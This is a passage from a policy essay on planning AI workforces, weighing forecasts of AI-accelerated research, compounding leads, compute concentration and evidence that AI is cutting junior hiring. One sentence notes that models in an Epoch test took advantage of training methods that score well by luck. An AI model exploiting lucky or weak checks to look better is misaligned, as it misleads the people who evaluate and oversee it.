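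Forecasts differ enough to change a workforce plan. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast society feels the effects. In medicine, for instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want reformers to ask how trials could be faster, rather than treat the delay as permanent or irrelevant.

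On this view, most of the deployment layer keeps its value. The hospital examples support this, since getting approvals, access to records and doctors' time took longer than writing the software. The backlog of security flaws also supports it, since a model found flaws faster than volunteers could repair them.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. They cite a trial in which expert reviewers rejected research papers written by agents. The Remote Labor Index is evidence against that part of their case, because its best score rose about sixteenfold in 13 months even though none of its grading is automatic.

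Agents may also remove some obstacles to adopting AI, such as old software, which has delayed AI much as working steam engines delayed electrification. GitHub, for example, replaced a large program in 14.5 weeks. Having an old system may soon be a weaker excuse for delay, though a hospital replacing one would still have to check that no patient's record had changed.

### If AI matches the best researchers

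In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said the second milestone was at least most of a decade away.

The argument starts with mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts that AI is better at solving well-defined problems than at inventing new theories. But AI companies mainly want recipes that make models train more efficiently or perform better, whether or not anyone can explain why they work. Trying thousands of combinations of existing ideas would therefore be worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

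The best evidence that this has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, studied the company for 11 weeks and estimated that it was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

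The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because a proof is either valid or not, whereas a training method can score well by luck, and ruling out luck requires more runs. The models in the Epoch test took advantage of this. The big laboratories have far more computing power than Epoch gave the models, so they can repeat runs more often, but checking a training method will still cost them more than checking a proof.

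Other forecasters are divided. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave a better than even chance that an "intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle of AI improving AI, will produce systems more capable than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put the chance at about 20% and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Even a 20% chance is high enough to matter in a ten-year workforce plan.

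If Patel is right, a target such as 15,000 practitioners could be out of date before a country reaches it. But Patel doesn't think today's models can take over most office jobs yet, and says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that their limited ability to learn makes them less productive at work. For example, an agent that can't learn how one ward records its drug doses needs somebody to keep explaining it. The forecast for ordinary workplaces therefore depends on automated research solving this problem first.

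### If a research lead compounds

Much of the case for putting deployment before research depends on borrowing other people's research at little cost. That could change if AI speeds up AI research and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Ajeya Cotra (2026) states this view best in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its Anthropic study, thinks the study shows that Anthropic has already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

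Suppose a leading laboratory takes 12 months to make one big improvement, six months to make the next and three months to make the one after that. A rival follows the same path six months behind. The table counts an unfinished improvement in proportion to the time spent on it.

| Months since the leader began | Leader's improvements | Rival's improvements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
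| 18 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 21 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The rival stays six months behind throughout, but by the end models improve three times as much in six months as they did at the start. The average gap between open-weight and proprietary models since January 2026, which is four months, therefore doesn't show how much they differ in capability. A planner should track how much models improve in four months.

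Computing power could strengthen the leaders' position. Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI earn more from each chip than their competitors do, so they can outbid them for new chips. Hiring more researchers would not enable a middle-sized country to compete for those chips.

Compounding is far from certain. If each improvement takes twice as much research as the last, a laboratory that works twice as fast makes improvements no faster than before. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but a national plan covers a much longer period.

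Adoption would still matter even with a research lead. The two companies can outbid others for chips only because so many customers pay to use their models. German dye makers also had a commanding lead, yet the United States still became more productive. The comparison is imperfect because a better AI model may help build its successor, whereas a better dye did not help chemists discover the next one. A lead might also matter more in computer attack and defence, where someone with a few months' advantage could do damage before others catch up.

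This view gives the United States and China a stronger reason to fund frontier research. For most other countries, the greater danger is losing access. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos only to selected organisations at first, and a hospital can't use research that its owner won't share. These countries would do better to negotiate access to models from several suppliers, and to keep people who can test them, than to fund a laboratory too small to compete.

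### Whether AI is reducing junior hiring

Agents are good at the small, well-defined tasks that employers used to give beginners. If employers respond by hiring fewer beginners, they may save money now and run short of experienced engineers later.

The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare employment in jobs more and less exposed to AI. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 13% in the most exposed jobs relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. The researchers compared workers within the same firms, so the relative decline can't be due to some firms doing badly overall.

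Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini studied 285,000 American firms in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025). They identified adopters by looking for job adverts for deployment staff, who would put generative AI into use. After adoption, junior employment fell at these firms compared with others. The main cause was reduced hiring rather than more departures, which makes the decline easy to miss because firms don't announce that they are hiring less.

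Other evidence is weaker or points the other way. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among the American workers most exposed to AI, and only tentative signs of slower hiring of young workers. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. In the customer support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, an AI assistant helped beginners most, which could make them more attractive to hire.

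American technology firms faced other pressures at about the same time. Interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and many firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. A tax change that took effect in 2022 also made firms spread deductions for software development over several years. Firms that want to shrink often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, so all of these pressures would hit the young hardest, even within a single firm. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found the same pattern when they left out technology firms, which makes these explanations less convincing but doesn't rule them out.

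AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some American jobs, including software development, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Congress reversed the tax change for domestic research in 2025, and if junior software hiring stays low even as interest rates and other conditions improve, the evidence that AI is reducing it will be stronger. The 2025 studies also cover a period before agents could rewrite half a million lines of code, so they may be a poor guide to the next few years.

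A country's supply of senior engineers would shrink only after a delay. Suppose an employer hires ten juniors a year, and half of them stay and become senior after five years. Seniors then work for 20 years before retiring, so the employer has 100 of them. It now cuts junior hiring to five a year.

| Years after the cut | Juniors promoted that year | Senior engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 |
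| 5 | 5 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 87.5 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 75 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 50 |

Cutting junior hiring appears to have no downside for five years. If the employer notices the shortage in year ten and immediately doubles its hiring, the new recruits won't be senior until year 15. It could recruit senior staff from competitors in the meantime, but not if every employer in the country has made the same cut. This is the best argument for Leslie Teo's proposal that governments treat early-career training as a public good.

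The shortage may not matter if, 15 years after the cut, agents can review each other's work and be held accountable for the results. But 75 seniors may be too few if organisations still want an experienced person to approve each system, as they do now. Juniors will also need different practice, since someone who has never written or repaired code may struggle to judge an agent's code. An employer could have juniors predict where an agent's work will fail, then check their predictions against a senior's review.

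### Choices that make sense in every case

Good tests are useful whichever forecast is right. A hospital that collects 500 old cases, with the letters its doctors agree were correct, gives agents something closer to the tests Bun had. It can use the same cases to compare suppliers or to check a new model before switching. The hospital will need to add cases as practice changes, and the collection won't catch every mistake, but it will probably outlast any particular tool. Clean records and clear access rules are also worth having in any case, because even the most capable agent can't use data it isn't allowed to see.

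People who define the task, test the result and take responsibility for it are a safer investment than people who only write routine code. If Patel's forecast is right, the need for the first group will eventually fall too, but probably later than the need for coders. Training should therefore combine technical skill with knowledge of a particular workplace, for example by having an engineer spend a year working with a hospital's pharmacists.

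Governments should set targets for working systems and treat the number of engineers as a forecast to revise every year. A minister can't tell from a target of 15,000 practitioners whether AI agents have made 8,000 enough, or whether cheaper software has created work for 25,000. The time it takes to fill a post would give an early sign of either. Shorter contracts with training providers would make it easier to adjust the plan.

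Hiring juniors is still a reasonable bet, even though Patel's forecast implies that some of their training will be wasted. In the example, keeping five extra juniors a year means paying them and using some of their seniors' time, and the employer can stop within a year if agents take over the senior work as well. If an employer stops training juniors and then finds it still needs senior engineers, it will wait at least five years for new ones.
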